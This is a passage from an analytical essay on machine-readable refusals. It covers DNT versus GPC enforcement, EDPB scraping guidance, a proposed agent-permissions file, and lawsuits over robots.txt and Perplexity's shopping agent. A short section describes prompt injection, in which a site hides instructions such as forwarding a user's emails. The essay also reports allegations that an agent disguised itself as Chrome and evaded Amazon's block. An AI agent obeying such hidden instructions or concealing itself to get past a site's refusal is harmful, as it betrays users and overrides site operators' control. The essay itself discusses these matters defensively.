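Some AI crawlers obey robots.txt even where no law requires it, so tests of crawlers cannot show how much difference a legal duty makes. Privacy law offers a closer comparison, because browsers have sent websites two very similar opt-out signals on behalf of their users. Sites had no legal duty to obey Do Not Track (DNT), and the web standards body W3C ended its work on it in 2019. California requires businesses to obey Global Privacy Control (GPC) and fines companies that don't.

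A privacy signal goes from the visitor to the website, unlike robots.txt, but the recipient has much the same task. Its software has to recognise an outsider's refusal and change how it handles data.

### One line in a request for a page

A browser sends some technical information whenever it requests a page. Each signal adds one line to it:

```
DNT: 1
Sec-GPC: 1
```

*Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019) defines a DNT value of 1 as a preference not to be tracked and 0 as a preference to allow tracking. If the user has not chosen, the browser must not send the header. *GPC Opt Out* (Grigsby, 2026) explains that GPC also uses a header of this kind. Software can read both equally easily, so the format cannot explain why sites responded to them differently.

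### How Do Not Track failed

Browser makers adopted DNT quickly. According to LWN, a technology news site, Microsoft added it to Internet Explorer in March 2011 and Apple added it to Safari a month later. In September 2011, the W3C set up a working group to standardise the signal. Google added DNT to Chrome in November 2012.

Almost nothing about the DNT header's meaning was settled. The W3C group's list of issues from that month included what the header meant, how detailed a choice users expected, whether browsers should switch it on by default, and what tracking was. A site that received the signal could not tell whether it had to stop collecting all data or could still measure its own traffic. The University of Oxford's *Do Not Track* (2020) also describes this problem.

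Fielding and Singer's final text defines tracking as collecting data about a user's activity "across multiple distinct contexts", and keeping, using or sharing that data outside the context it came from. On this definition, an advertising network that combines a person's visits to a newspaper's site and a shoe shop's site is tracking them, but a newspaper that counts its own readers is not. The specification lets a site declare which set of compliance rules it follows, but leaves other documents to define what the site must do when it receives a refusal.

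The default setting mattered because advertisers would lose far more data if browsers sent DNT for everyone. They could also argue that a default did not express any user's wish. The final text therefore requires a deliberate choice by the user. The same doubt applies to robots.txt files in which a hosting platform refuses AI training for customers who never asked it to.

After about two and a half years of talks, the Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry body, left the W3C's Do Not Track group. In its letter, which AdExchanger's *Ad industry consortium quits Do Not Track group* reproduces, the alliance accused co-chair Peter Swire of abandoning the accepted procedure and quoted another participant, Jonathan Mayer, who called the talks "the absence of process". A second industry body, the Network Advertising Initiative, explained why it also gave up in *It Is Time to Move On from the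 W3C “Do Not Track*.

The complaints about procedure may have been justified, but the advertisers also had a commercial reason to leave. Their business used the data that DNT was meant to cut off, and they could keep collecting it if the talks failed. Marketing Dive reported that the US Federal Trade Commission and other policymakers had been relying on the industry to produce an alternative to legislation. That gave the companies an incentive to join the talks, but no rule would take effect if they walked out.

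The W3C closed the group on 17 January 2019 (xueyuan, 2019). Fielding and Singer write that it closed because too few sites and browsers had deployed the specification as written and nobody seemed to be planning to. According to the University of Oxford page, very few services ever respected DNT because there was neither regulation nor standardisation.

### A signal that invokes an existing right

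The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) lets the state's residents tell a business to stop selling their personal information or sharing it for advertising based on their activity across sites. Originally, they had to find and click a "Do Not Sell My Personal Information" link on every website. With GPC, they make the choice once and the browser sends it to each site they visit. According to the California Attorney General, a business must treat the signal the same way as a click on the link.

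The signal therefore has a defined legal effect without any agreement among advertisers. Like a copyright reservation, it invokes a right that already exists. But GPC is a closer model for a limit on continuing behaviour, because it limits what a business does with data on every later visit, whereas a reservation under the EU directive stops a company from making copies.

Cosmetics retailer Sephora was the first company to pay a penalty over the GPC signal, in August 2022. It had let other companies install trackers on its website, which could record what a customer put in a shopping basket, down to the brand of eyeliner. The Attorney General considered this a sale even though Sephora received better ad targeting in return rather than money. Sephora had neither disclosed the sale nor processed GPC signals, and it did not fix the violations within the 30 days the law then allowed. It agreed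 to pay $1.2 million. Businesses lost their automatic right to those 30 days in January 2023.

### Fines in 2025 and 2026

California's privacy law has two main enforcers, the Attorney General and a specialised agency, CalPrivacy. The table draws on their announcements, including the Attorney General's *On Data Privacy Day, Attorney General Bonta Focuses on Surveillance Pricing* (2026) and CalPrivacy's *Federal Express to Change Practices and Pay Close to $3 Million Fine* (2026) and *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026). The Disney figure comes from Bloomberg Government's *Disney Hit With Record Fine in California Privacy Settlement* (2026), and the details on Polaris, a maker of off-road vehicles, come from De La Torre's *CalPrivacy's Polaris Enforcement* (2026).

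| Announced | Company | Amount | Alleged failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Sephora | $1.2 million | Did not process GPC signals or disclose its sale of data |
| July 2025 | Healthline | $1.55 million | Did not let readers opt out of targeted advertising |
| September 2025 | Tractor Supply | $1.35 million | Violations of the CCPA, including not honouring browser signals |
| October 2025 | Sling TV | $530,000 | Made opting out confusing, and protected children's data poorly |
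| November 2025 | Jam City | $1.4 million | Offered no valid opt-out in any of its 21 mobile apps |
| February 2026 | Disney | $2.75 million | Did not fully stop selling or sharing data after people opted out |
| March 2026 | PlayOn Sports | $1.10 million | Offered no effective way to opt out |
| May 2026 | General Motors | $12.75 million | Shared data from connected cars |
| November 2026 | FedEx | $2.975 million | Did not honour browser signals, and denied selling or sharing data |
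| November 2026 | Hertz | $1.55 million | Did not process browser signals, and made opting out harder than necessary |
| November 2026 | Filson | $217,987 | Systemic failures to comply with the CCPA |
| November 2026 | Polaris | $910,986 | Used trackers that ignored browser signals |

The November cases against FedEx, Hertz and Polaris brought in about $5.4 million, more than four times Sephora's penalty. These sums are modest for large companies, but the orders also require continuing work. Hertz must test its opt-outs every quarter on different browsers and devices. An officer or director of Polaris must certify compliance every year for three years. Filson, an outdoor clothing company that could not afford a multi-million-dollar fine, must stop selling data collected from customers' devices until it can certify that it complies.

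CalPrivacy also counts violations in a way that allows larger penalties. Some of Polaris's trackers sent a visitor's browser to one advertising company, whose code then passed data to several others. De La Torre reports that the agency counted each prohibited transfer separately and found at least five violations for every affected visit. By contrast, a photographer who sues an AI company over one ignored reservation may recover little more than a licence fee.

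These violations are also much easier to detect than unauthorised AI training. Trackers run in the visitor's browser, so an investigator can switch on the signal, load a page and watch which companies receive data. At Polaris, CalPrivacy saw a tracker send data to Meta as a user clicked "Decline All".

CalPrivacy also expects businesses to make sure that the companies they send data to honour the opt-out. Lara Kehoe Hoffman, CalPrivacy's enforcement head, said in the Hertz announcement that companies could not "shift responsibility to others". The working group on AI preferences is still debating a similar rule for companies that distribute models.

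California's approach is spreading to other states. Colorado and Connecticut joined an investigation of businesses that ignore GPC, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Announces Joint Investigative Privacy Sweep* (2025). The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison reaches $150,000 settlement with Polaris* (2026) reports that Minnesota investigated Polaris with CalPrivacy and obtained a separate $150,000 settlement, its first under the state's privacy act.

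But every company in the table settled, and Polaris did not admit liability, so no court had to decide in these cases how far the duty to obey a signal extends.

### The duty reaches browsers in 2027

Since January 2026, websites have had to confirm to users that they honoured a GPC opt-out. Grigsby complains that many cookie banners do this so confusingly that the confusion may be deliberate.

From January 2027, the California Opt Me Out Act will require browsers to offer an easy-to-use opt-out signal. People who have never heard of GPC may then come across it in their settings, but they will still have to switch it on.

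CalPrivacy (2026) proposed further rules on 4 December. They would name GPC as a valid signal and require a business to honour it before starting any tracking technology that sells or shares data. They would also clarify how the signal applies to profiles without a person's name. The public can comment until 20 January 2027. The agency has already fined companies over signals without naming GPC in its rules, but an express reference would leave businesses less room to argue about the format.

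### How many websites obey

Many sites ignore GPC even when a law backs it. *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (2023) examined the 25,000 most popular websites. In November 2022, three months after the Sephora settlement, 2,429 of them had an opt-out link, and only 212 of those respected GPC. A year later, 814 sites respected it, though the increase is partly uncertain because the earlier figure counts only sites with a link. Some sites removed their links during the year, and most of those offered no other way to opt out.

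Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, followed 11,708 sites. For sites that appeared to sell or share data and stored a visitor's opt-out status in at least one of four standard formats, they checked whether GPC changed every stored status.

| Month | Sites checked | Sites that fully recorded the opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 3,226 | 1,411 (44%) |
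| February 2024 | 3,402 | 1,473 (43%) |
| April 2024 | 3,566 | 1,620 (45%) |

Only about a third of the sites that appeared to sell or share data used any of the four formats, so the percentages do not describe the rest. A stored opt-out status also does not prove that the site stopped selling or sharing data.

The lack of progress over these months is consistent with weak enforcement. By April 2024 the Attorney General had announced only two settlements under the act, and only Sephora's concerned the signal. Several more companies had paid penalties by April 2026, when the privacy firm webXray published an audit. *Websites break California privacy law at industrial scale, survey finds* (The Markup, 2026) reports that webXray still found signs of "industrial-scale noncompliance" and estimated that fines for all the sites could total billions of dollars. It is too early to measure the effect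 of the November fines.

A legal duty can also change how companies treat people it does not protect. *Measuring Compliance with the California Consumer Privacy Act Over Space and Time* (2024) found 581 websites that showed an opt-out link in at least one US state by the end of its measurements. Most showed it in every state tested, including Illinois, which had no comparable law. The study measured only links, so it doesn't show that sites honour GPC outside California, but it suggests that some companies find it easier to apply one rule to everyone.

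### What the law can take credit for

GPC and DNT differ in scope as well as legal status. GPC stops a business from selling data or sharing it for advertising, whereas DNT was also meant to cover the collection of data across sites. GPC's narrower scope makes it less burdensome for businesses to obey.

GPC also arrived when many websites already had software for handling opt-outs, and a developer could connect the signal to the system that processed clicks on the opt-out link. Sites that received DNT in 2011 often had no such system. But companies built many of these systems because of privacy laws, so this advantage also came partly from legislation.

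Every major browser offered DNT by the end of 2012, whereas California has had to pass a law to make browsers offer an opt-out signal. If browser support were enough, DNT should have done better than GPC. However, DNT's wide availability may also have made it a bigger threat to advertisers, who would have lost more revenue by honouring it. GPC will face a similar test if many more people use it after January 2027.

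The legal duty is still the most convincing explanation for the difference. It defined what GPC means, which the DNT group had failed to do by negotiation, and it made ignoring the signal expensive for at least some companies. The measurements suggest that a law can raise compliance from almost none to partial, but that publishing the rule and fining one retailer is not enough to make most sites obey.

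### The missing format in European privacy law

Article 21(5) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets users of online services object by automated means, using technical specifications, to the use of their data. Baycloud's *The IABEU's Consent & Transparency Framework fails to meet increasing demand*, a blog post from a company in the consent business, cites Article 21(5) as one of several European requirements for a browser-based consent signal.

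That interpretation goes too far. The article covers objection, not consent, and it neither specifies a format nor requires browser makers to build one. The right to object is also limited. A company must stop direct marketing when a person objects, but in many other cases it may continue despite an objection if it can show compelling reasons that override the person's interests.

The W3C's DNT group had its mandate extended so that it could discuss consent under European law, according to xueyuan, but it closed less than a year after the GDPR took effect. The EU was left with a legal right to object by automated means but no widely recognised signal for exercising it, whereas DNT had a format but no legal right attached.

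In November 2025, the European Commission proposed filling the gap through its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments separate from the AI omnibus. Websites would have to let people give or refuse consent, and object to direct marketing, in machine-readable form, and would have to respect those choices. Larger browser makers would have to provide the means to send these choices, and European standards bodies would write the format. Media services, many of which depend on advertising, would be exempt.

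The Digital Omnibus rules on privacy signals do not appear to have become law by early December 2026. Even if they do, they would have a limited effect on AI training, because the only objections the proposed signal covers are those to direct marketing.

### Robots.txt as evidence of what people expect

European privacy regulators are meanwhile considering a different signal. In July, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). The draft covers private companies that collect personal data from other organisations' websites to train generative AI. Personal data includes names, contact details and pictures of identifiable people, so a company can breach the GDPR by scraping a forum even if nothing on it is protected by copyright.

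A company needs a legal basis for collecting such data. Asking millions of strangers for consent is impractical, so AI developers usually rely on "legitimate interests". They must show that they have a legitimate aim, that they need the data for it, and that the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh their own. The last condition is called the balancing test.

In that test, the EDPB gives weight to what people can reasonably expect, and gives two examples of how a website's signals affect this. In the first, someone uploads data to an open platform that does not prohibit scraping and tells its users that scraping is possible, so that person can reasonably expect AI developers to collect the data. In the second, the platform refuses scraping in robots.txt, uses a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep bots out) and states that it does not allow AI development with its users' data. Its users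 cannot reasonably expect such scraping, which weakens the developer's case.

The second example combines three measures, so it does not show how much robots.txt would count alone. Under the guidelines, the effect of a site's measures on users' expectations also depends on whether users know about the measures. This is a serious limitation, since more than half of the artists in the survey described earlier had never heard of robots.txt. A plain statement to users probably matters more here than robots.txt.

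The EDPB gives robots.txt a more direct role under data minimisation, the rule that a company may collect only the personal data it needs. It says a developer should exclude websites that "clearly oppose" scraping through measures such as robots.txt, ai.txt or a CAPTCHA before collecting anything. This recommendation doesn't depend on what users know. But the link to minimisation is weak, because a website's refusal does not show whether a developer needs the data.

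The EDPB states that the absence of a robots.txt file is not consent. Although a website's refusal can count against a scraper, the lack of one does not by itself make the scraping lawful.

In one example, a developer uses only text that people have clearly made public, leaves out works whose rightholders have objected to text and data mining, and adds safeguards against the model repeating personal data. The EDPB considers that such a developer may generally pass the balancing test. A copyright reservation could thus help protect people mentioned in a work, even if they have no rights in it.

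Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, a developer that ignores robots.txt would not automatically break the law, but it would have to defend its decision to an authority that can impose GDPR fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. The consultation on the draft ended on 30 October 2026, and IAPP's *Web scraping for generative AI is subject to the GDPR* expects no major changes to the draft's structure. Even the final guidelines would not bind courts.

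### Whose refusal it is

In *Why Europe’s new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark*, Hinfey asks how far a file built for robots can represent a person's wishes. Hinfey is an executive at the web-scraping company Zyte, which has a commercial interest in the answer, but the objection is good. A platform writes one robots.txt file for all its users, so its choice applies to everyone, whether or not they want AI models to learn from their posts.

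Hinfey also warns of "accidental monopolies". A platform could refuse outside scrapers to protect the value of its data and then train its own model on the same posts. The guidelines would support the refusal, but they do not address a company's use of its own data, which the GDPR regulates separately. A platform could also give access only to the AI company that pays it. The platform's users would gain little privacy from either arrangement.

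The argument for the EDPB's approach is that individuals can do little themselves. In its guidelines, the EDPB points out that people find it hard to keep their data from scrapers even when they know about scraping, and that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. A refusal that software can check before collecting data may be the only one that comes in time. People also decide what to publish partly based on what a platform promises. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons concludes that scrapers "cannot simply point to public accessibility" when a platform has clearly refused AI training.

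The EDPB's position is more convincing as a rule for scrapers than as a way for people to express their own choices. It makes sense to hold a company to a platform's refusal that it could easily have read, whatever the platform's motives. But the people whose data is scraped still need their own way to refuse. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) makes the related criticism that the EDPB admits developers may not know what data they have collected and cannot easily make a model unlearn it, but does not always adjust its requirements accordingly.

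The EDPB's guidelines also suggest an optional safeguard for individuals: a developer could create an opt-out list where people identify their accounts on particular websites before it collects any data. People would have to find each developer's list and enter the accounts they want left alone, much as Californians once had to find an opt-out link on every site. GPC removed that burden for the sale of data, but no equivalent signal lets a person tell every AI developer not to train on their posts.

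## Signals addressed to AI agents that act on websites

A website may want to limit what a visiting AI agent does, whereas Global Privacy Control carries a visitor's refusal to the website. A shop might let an agent compare prices but not place orders, and a forum might let one read posts but not write them. Researchers have proposed a format for such limits, the closest thing yet to a machine-readable rule about what an AI system does. California law requires many businesses to honour Global Privacy Control, but no comparable law appears to make agents obey the proposed format, so companies in the United States have turned to older laws on copyright, computer access and contracts.

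### How an agent's visit differs from a crawl

A crawler collects pages for the company that runs it, usually without logging in. An agent visits a site to carry out a person's request, and may use that person's account, delivery address and payment card. It can cause problems that a crawler rarely does, such as buying the wrong item or sending a message in the person's name. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rate of actions also matters, since one automated form submission may be acceptable but hundreds per second may overwhelm a server.

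Websites may also find it hard to tell an agent from its user. Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, runs on the user's computer much as Google Chrome does, and has an optional agent called the Assistant. Judge Smith's opinion for a US appeals court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) describes how the agent works. When a user asks for a product on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Amazon's servers communicate only with the user's browser.

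OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation differ on whether robots.txt applies when a person starts the visit. OpenAI makes an exception for these visits, which has some logic because an ordinary browser doesn't check the file when somebody clicks a link. But a person who clicks a link also sees the site's advertising and reads at human speed, and an agent doesn't have to do either.

Robots.txt only lists the addresses that a bot may or may not fetch, so it would not be enough to control what agents do on a website even if every company obeyed it. For example, a shop cannot use it to let an agent open a product page but forbid the agent to press the "Buy" button there.

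### A file that lists permitted actions

Marro and colleagues propose a file called agent-permissions.json, in which website owners can state what agents may do on their sites. Many sites cannot distinguish useful agents from harmful bots, so they block anything that looks automated or require it to solve a CAPTCHA. The researchers argue that if agents could read a site's rules, the site could admit those that follow them and concentrate on blocking the rest.

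The file has a fixed address on the site. A page can also link to a file of its own, which then overrides the general one. Suppose a photographer sells prints on a website where visitors can comment on pictures. The main part of the file might look like this:

```
"resource_rules": [
  { "verb": "click_element", "selector": ".delete",
    "allowed": false },
  { "verb": "click_element", "selector": "#buy",
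    "allowed": true,
    "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true } },
  { "verb": "submit_form", "selector": "#comment",
    "allowed": true,
    "modifiers": { "rate_limit":
      { "max_requests": 10, "window_seconds": 3600 } } }
],
"action_guidelines": [
  { "directive": "MUST NOT",
    "description": "Ask photographers for discounts." }
]
```

Each resource rule has a verb that names a kind of action and a selector that picks out part of a page. Selectors use the same notation that web designers use to style pages. Here, ".delete" means every element labelled "delete", and "#buy" means the single element named "buy". Modifiers add conditions, such as a limit of ten comments an hour. The last entry is an action guideline, written in ordinary language because no single button corresponds to the behaviour.

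A customer now asks an agent to order a print, comment on twelve pictures, close an old account and negotiate a lower price.

| What the agent tries to do | What the file says | What reads the rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press "Buy" | Allowed if a person confirms | Software that controls the browser | The agent waits for the customer's confirmation |
| Post twelve comments in a few minutes | At most ten an hour | Software that controls the browser | Ten comments go through and two must wait |
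| Press "Delete account" | Forbidden | Software that controls the browser | The click never reaches the page |
| Write to the photographer asking for a discount | Forbidden by a guideline | The language model | Depends on whether the model follows the guideline |

An agent usually operates a browser through a driver, a program that turns the model's decisions into clicks and keystrokes. Before carrying out a click, the driver can check the resource rules and discard any command they forbid, even if the model has misread the rule or never seen it.

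The guideline has no such check. The agent's software adds it to the model's prompt, and Marro and colleagues acknowledge that this cannot guarantee compliance. They built a Python library that applies the resource rules, and a tool that writes the file from a site owner's plain instructions. These show that the format can work, but the researchers give no figures on how often models follow the guidelines.

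The closest measurements are of software that only fetches pages. Most of the third-party ChatGPT services that researchers tested in 2024 never requested robots.txt, and software like that would not find the new file either. Marro and colleagues therefore want the makers of widely used agent software to turn on the checks by default, so that a company would have to decide to ignore them.

The photographer could verify compliance with only some of the rules. The server can count comments, but it cannot distinguish a purchase the customer confirmed from one the agent made alone. A regulator enforcing the confirmation rule would need records from the customer or the agent's developer.

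The file can also direct agents to an API, an interface that lets programs use a site without clicking on its pages. The API gives the photographer firmer control, because a program cannot use a function that the API doesn't offer. But agents may use the ordinary pages when the API lacks a function they need, so the photographer would still need rules for those pages.

Most other formats cover different problems. The vocabulary under discussion at the IETF concerns what companies do with data. The llms.txt format gives language models a summary of a site and links to its main pages, but restricts nothing. One version of ai.txt has rules for individual parts of a page, but it mainly governs what an AI system does with the content of those parts and cannot forbid a click or require a person's approval. Cloudflare's Pay per Crawl makes crawlers pay before they receive a page, but has no rules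 about what they do there.

Marro and colleagues expect their file to appeal most to sites that provide information or services, including online shops and booking sites. They concede that it suits advertising-funded sites less well, because even a polite agent doesn't look at advertisements. But online shops such as Amazon can also have advertising interests. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Perplexity argues that Amazon wants to keep agents out because they undermine its advertising and upselling.

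### Why fixed software should read the rules

Guidelines that websites write for AI models conflict with the way developers protect agents. In an attack known as prompt injection, a dishonest site can hide instructions in a page, such as an instruction to forward the user's emails. Developers therefore train agents to treat text on web pages as information and to take instructions only from the user and the developer. An agent trained this way may also disregard a site's legitimate rules, but one that readily obeys text on web pages is easier to hijack.

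Marro and colleagues recommend that an agent's software treat the whole file as untrusted input, keep the site's rules separate from the user's task, and limit which parts of the file can influence critical actions. This is sensible security advice, but it makes guidelines a poor basis for a legal duty, because a developer whose agent ignored a guideline could say, perhaps truthfully, that the agent had mistaken it for an attack.

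Resource rules largely avoid the conflict if the driver uses them only to withhold actions. A malicious file that forbids every click can stop an agent from finishing its task, but it can't make the agent send money to a stranger. It is therefore safer for software to automatically obey prohibitions than instructions to act.

These files can still harm the user. A subscription service could allow agents to sign customers up but not to press "Cancel". A law that made such files binding would need exceptions for cases like this. The driver could not apply those exceptions by itself, because it only matches actions against rules and cannot judge whether a rule is fair.

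Fixed software can also enforce only a small part of what a site may want. An agent barred from one button could use another with the same effect, and a rule such as "do not impersonate an administrator" cannot be written as a selector. A binding signal could work fairly reliably for particular clicks and forms, but compliance with rules about broader conduct would still depend on the model.

### How a site can recognise an agent

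To enforce its rules on AI agents, a site has to detect when one is visiting. Browsers and bots identify themselves with each request in a line called the user-agent string, which is easy to fake.

Web Bot Auth, a scheme in development at the IETF, lets websites verify who operates an agent. The operator publishes a public key and signs each request with the matching private key. The website checks the signature against the public key, so nobody without the private key can pose as that operator's agent. But an agent can leave out the signature and present itself as an ordinary browser, and a valid signature doesn't prove that the agent will follow the site's rules.

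An agent that expects a site to refuse it also has an incentive to hide its identity. According to Smith, Perplexity's decision not to use a user-agent string that identified its agent was "at the core of the dispute" with Amazon, because Amazon could have used that string to block the agent. Technical standards make honest identification possible, but agents that sites want to exclude will probably identify themselves only if a law or contract requires it.

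### Ziff Davis v OpenAI and the sign on the lawn

A refusal has less legal basis in US copyright law than in EU copyright law, because the United States has no text and data mining exception that rightholders can opt out of. AI companies there rely mainly on fair use, which courts assess case by case and which has no provision for rightholders to reserve their rights.

Ziff Davis, a publisher whose staff helped edit the RSL licensing standard, relied on section 1201 of the US Copyright Act, which forbids anyone to circumvent a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a protected work. It argued that its robots.txt files, in which it told OpenAI's crawler GPTBot not to scrape its sites, were such a measure.

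On 15 December 2025, Stein, a federal judge in New York, dismissed Ziff Davis's section 1201 claim against OpenAI (*In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*). Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (2025) quotes the judge's reasoning. Under section 1201, a measure controls access if a visitor must apply information, such as a password, or a process or treatment to get in. A crawler needs none of these to fetch a page disallowed by robots.txt, so Stein compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign. According to Courthouse News, he added that Ziff Davis had at most alleged that OpenAI disregarded instructions.

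Ziff Davis asked to amend the claim with more detail about how OpenAI understood robots.txt, industry practice, and how OpenAI had changed GPTBot's handling of the file. Stein refused. The additional facts could show that OpenAI knew about the requests, but not that the file kept anyone out.

The ruling does not make OpenAI's copying lawful. Stein also dismissed a claim for unjust enrichment but let several others continue. Other courts can disagree with him on section 1201, though his reading matches the robots.txt specification, under which the rules do not authorise access. His reading also supports the narrower interpretation of the Advocate General's test for live answers in the EU, since that test has similar wording on effective technical measures.

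The ruling may also weaken robots.txt under computer access law. The US Supreme Court has suggested that the legality of access can depend on whether a technical "gate" is up or down. *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, on Eric Goldman's blog, concludes that a scraper could now cite Stein's decision to argue that robots.txt instructions are legally irrelevant. That argument may go too far, because a notice that blocks nothing can still be evidence that a company knew it was unwelcome, which matters under laws where liability depends on knowledge or permission.

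Google also sued SerpApi, a company that scrapes its search results, under section 1201. A judge dismissed the suit in July 2026, but Techdirt reports that Google may file it again.

### Amazon v Perplexity and the question of who visits a website

Amazon relied on computer access law to keep Perplexity's shopping agent out of its store. In a letter sent to Perplexity on 31 October 2025, Amazon said that Perplexity had once agreed to keep its agents out until the two companies reached terms (Amazon, 2025). In August 2025 Amazon detected the agent from Perplexity's Comet browser in the store, and accused Perplexity of concealing it by identifying Comet as Google Chrome.

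Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that, according to the complaint, Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that evaded the barrier. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the agent's user-agent string after Amazon first blocked the agent.

In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. The relevant part of the CFAA covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information by doing so. A company can sue if its losses reach $5,000 within a year. Amazon said it had spent more than that on staff time to detect and block Comet.

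The district court initially sided with Amazon, though it indicated the decision was close. On 9 March 2026 it ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had collected there. Jones Day explains that the judge relied on *Power Ventures*, an earlier case about a company that sent messages through Facebook with the permission of Facebook users. The company became liable under the CFAA because it continued after Facebook told it to stop. On that reasoning, a website's refusal can override a user's consent. However, Facebook had refused by letter, so the case gives little guidance on whether a file addressed to machines would be enough.

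The order against Perplexity never took full effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, suspended it within days. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) reports that the court overturned the order on 4 August, becoming the first federal appeals court to consider how federal law applies to AI agents.

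The appeals court held that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed its computers at all. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or an organisation. Smith writes that the Assistant is a tool, however advanced, and that the customer is the one who enters Amazon's store with its help. Perplexity's servers received screenshots and sent instructions, but did not communicate directly with Amazon's. The claim under Californian law failed for the same reason.

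Amazon's best counterargument was that Perplexity's servers direct the agent. A customer who asks for running shoes does not choose each click, so the agent does much more than a browser that fills in a saved address. The court accepted that no earlier case matched the facts. It resolved the doubt partly through the rule of lenity, under which courts interpret ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favor. It also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity gain access.

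The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had argued that the agent might not find customers the best price or delivery method, and that it created security risks. Smith considered the damage to Amazon's reputation speculative, partly because customers had chosen to use the agent. Only one of the security examples involved a shopping site, and it was not Amazon.

Because the claim failed on access, the court never decided whether Amazon's refusal had removed any authorisation. The question could return, because some agents use a browser that runs on the AI company's own servers, which contact the shop directly. A court could more easily find that the company itself had accessed the shop, and *Power Ventures* would then favour the shop. A refusal might therefore bind one agent but not another that places the same order, because of where each browser runs.

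The opinion does not rule out that result. It covers only access under these two laws, on the evidence before the court, and does not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways if it exercised more control. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision but warns that Perplexity may still face other claims. In comments on the same post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, expects courts to examine closely what each agent's developer does for its users. He thinks this could produce inconsistent rulings and expensive lawsuits, because nobody yet knows how much help makes the developer responsible.

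Amazon tried again to have the ruling changed, but the Ninth Circuit left it in place on 10 September 2026, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

### Refusals backed by a contract

The appeals court noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Amazon did so within weeks, blocking Meta's new AI assistant, Muse, from 20 September after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that customers saw a message saying that access by an unauthorised agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use".

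Amazon complains that Meta's Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says it securely stores anything users share, and that Muse can use passwords and payment details without seeing them. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with how its own servers worked. The accusation could matter beyond the contract dispute, because the appeals ruling depended on how those servers worked and the court left open how it would rule on different facts. No court appears to have ruled on the amended complaint by early December 2026.

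Amazon could use contract law against its customers instead of the companies behind the agents. A contract normally binds only those who agreed to it, and Amazon's customers accept its conditions, whereas Meta and Perplexity may not have done so on behalf of their agents. Amazon can close the account of a customer who uses a banned agent. It could perhaps also sue that customer, although few shops want to sue their customers.

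Goldman warns that if many sites adopt such terms, ordinary users could break them without knowing, since few people check whether each site they visit allows agents. He acknowledges that Amazon had made its refusal very clear and that websites need legal protection against hostile visitors. But he expects site operators to claim more than they need whenever the law backs their wishes.

Contracts could give a permissions file legal force without a new statute. A shop could require customers to use only agents that identify themselves and follow its agent-permissions.json file. If an agent broke the file's rules, the customer would be in breach of contract. The agent's software could check those rules before every click. The photographer in the earlier example could include the same condition in the terms for customer accounts.

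The drawback is that the duty would fall on the customer, who usually cannot tell whether an agent's software reads the file. The developer can tell, and could accept the duty directly, for instance when registering to use a shop's API. A developer has a reason to accept if the shop offers better access in return, but little reason to accept terms that exclude its agent altogether, which is what Amazon wanted from Meta.

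## Arguments for and against extending the model to AI behaviour

A shop can bind a customer's agent through the terms of the customer's account, but most people whom an AI system could harm have no contract with its user or its developer. For example, an actor has no contract with a stranger who clones their voice, nor do neighbours have one with someone who follows a chatbot's instructions for making a poison gas. The table applies the five parts of a binding signal to these two cases and to three from earlier sections.

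| What the AI company or its system does | Right or duty behind a refusal | Format | Who must look for it | Can outsiders detect a breach? | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies a page for training | Copyright, which a reservation restores | robots.txt and its rivals, with no agreed list | Model providers, under the AI Act | Rarely | Damages, court orders, AI Office fines |
| Answers from a live page | Copyright and the press publishers' right, for some answers | Cloudflare's and Microsoft's terms, but no shared one | No express duty | Often | Damages and court orders, if the answer infringes |
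| Buys or posts on a site that forbids agents | Mostly the customer's contract with the site | A proposed permissions file | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | Sometimes | A closed account, perhaps a contract claim |
| Generates the likeness of someone who has objected | In Denmark, a proposed right over sharing | None | Nobody before the system generates it | Once someone shares it | Removal from platforms |
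| Gives dangerous technical help | No individual's right, only a general prohibition | None needed | Does not apply | Rarely, except by testing the system | Whatever the prohibition provides |

### Where a website's refusal has a right behind it

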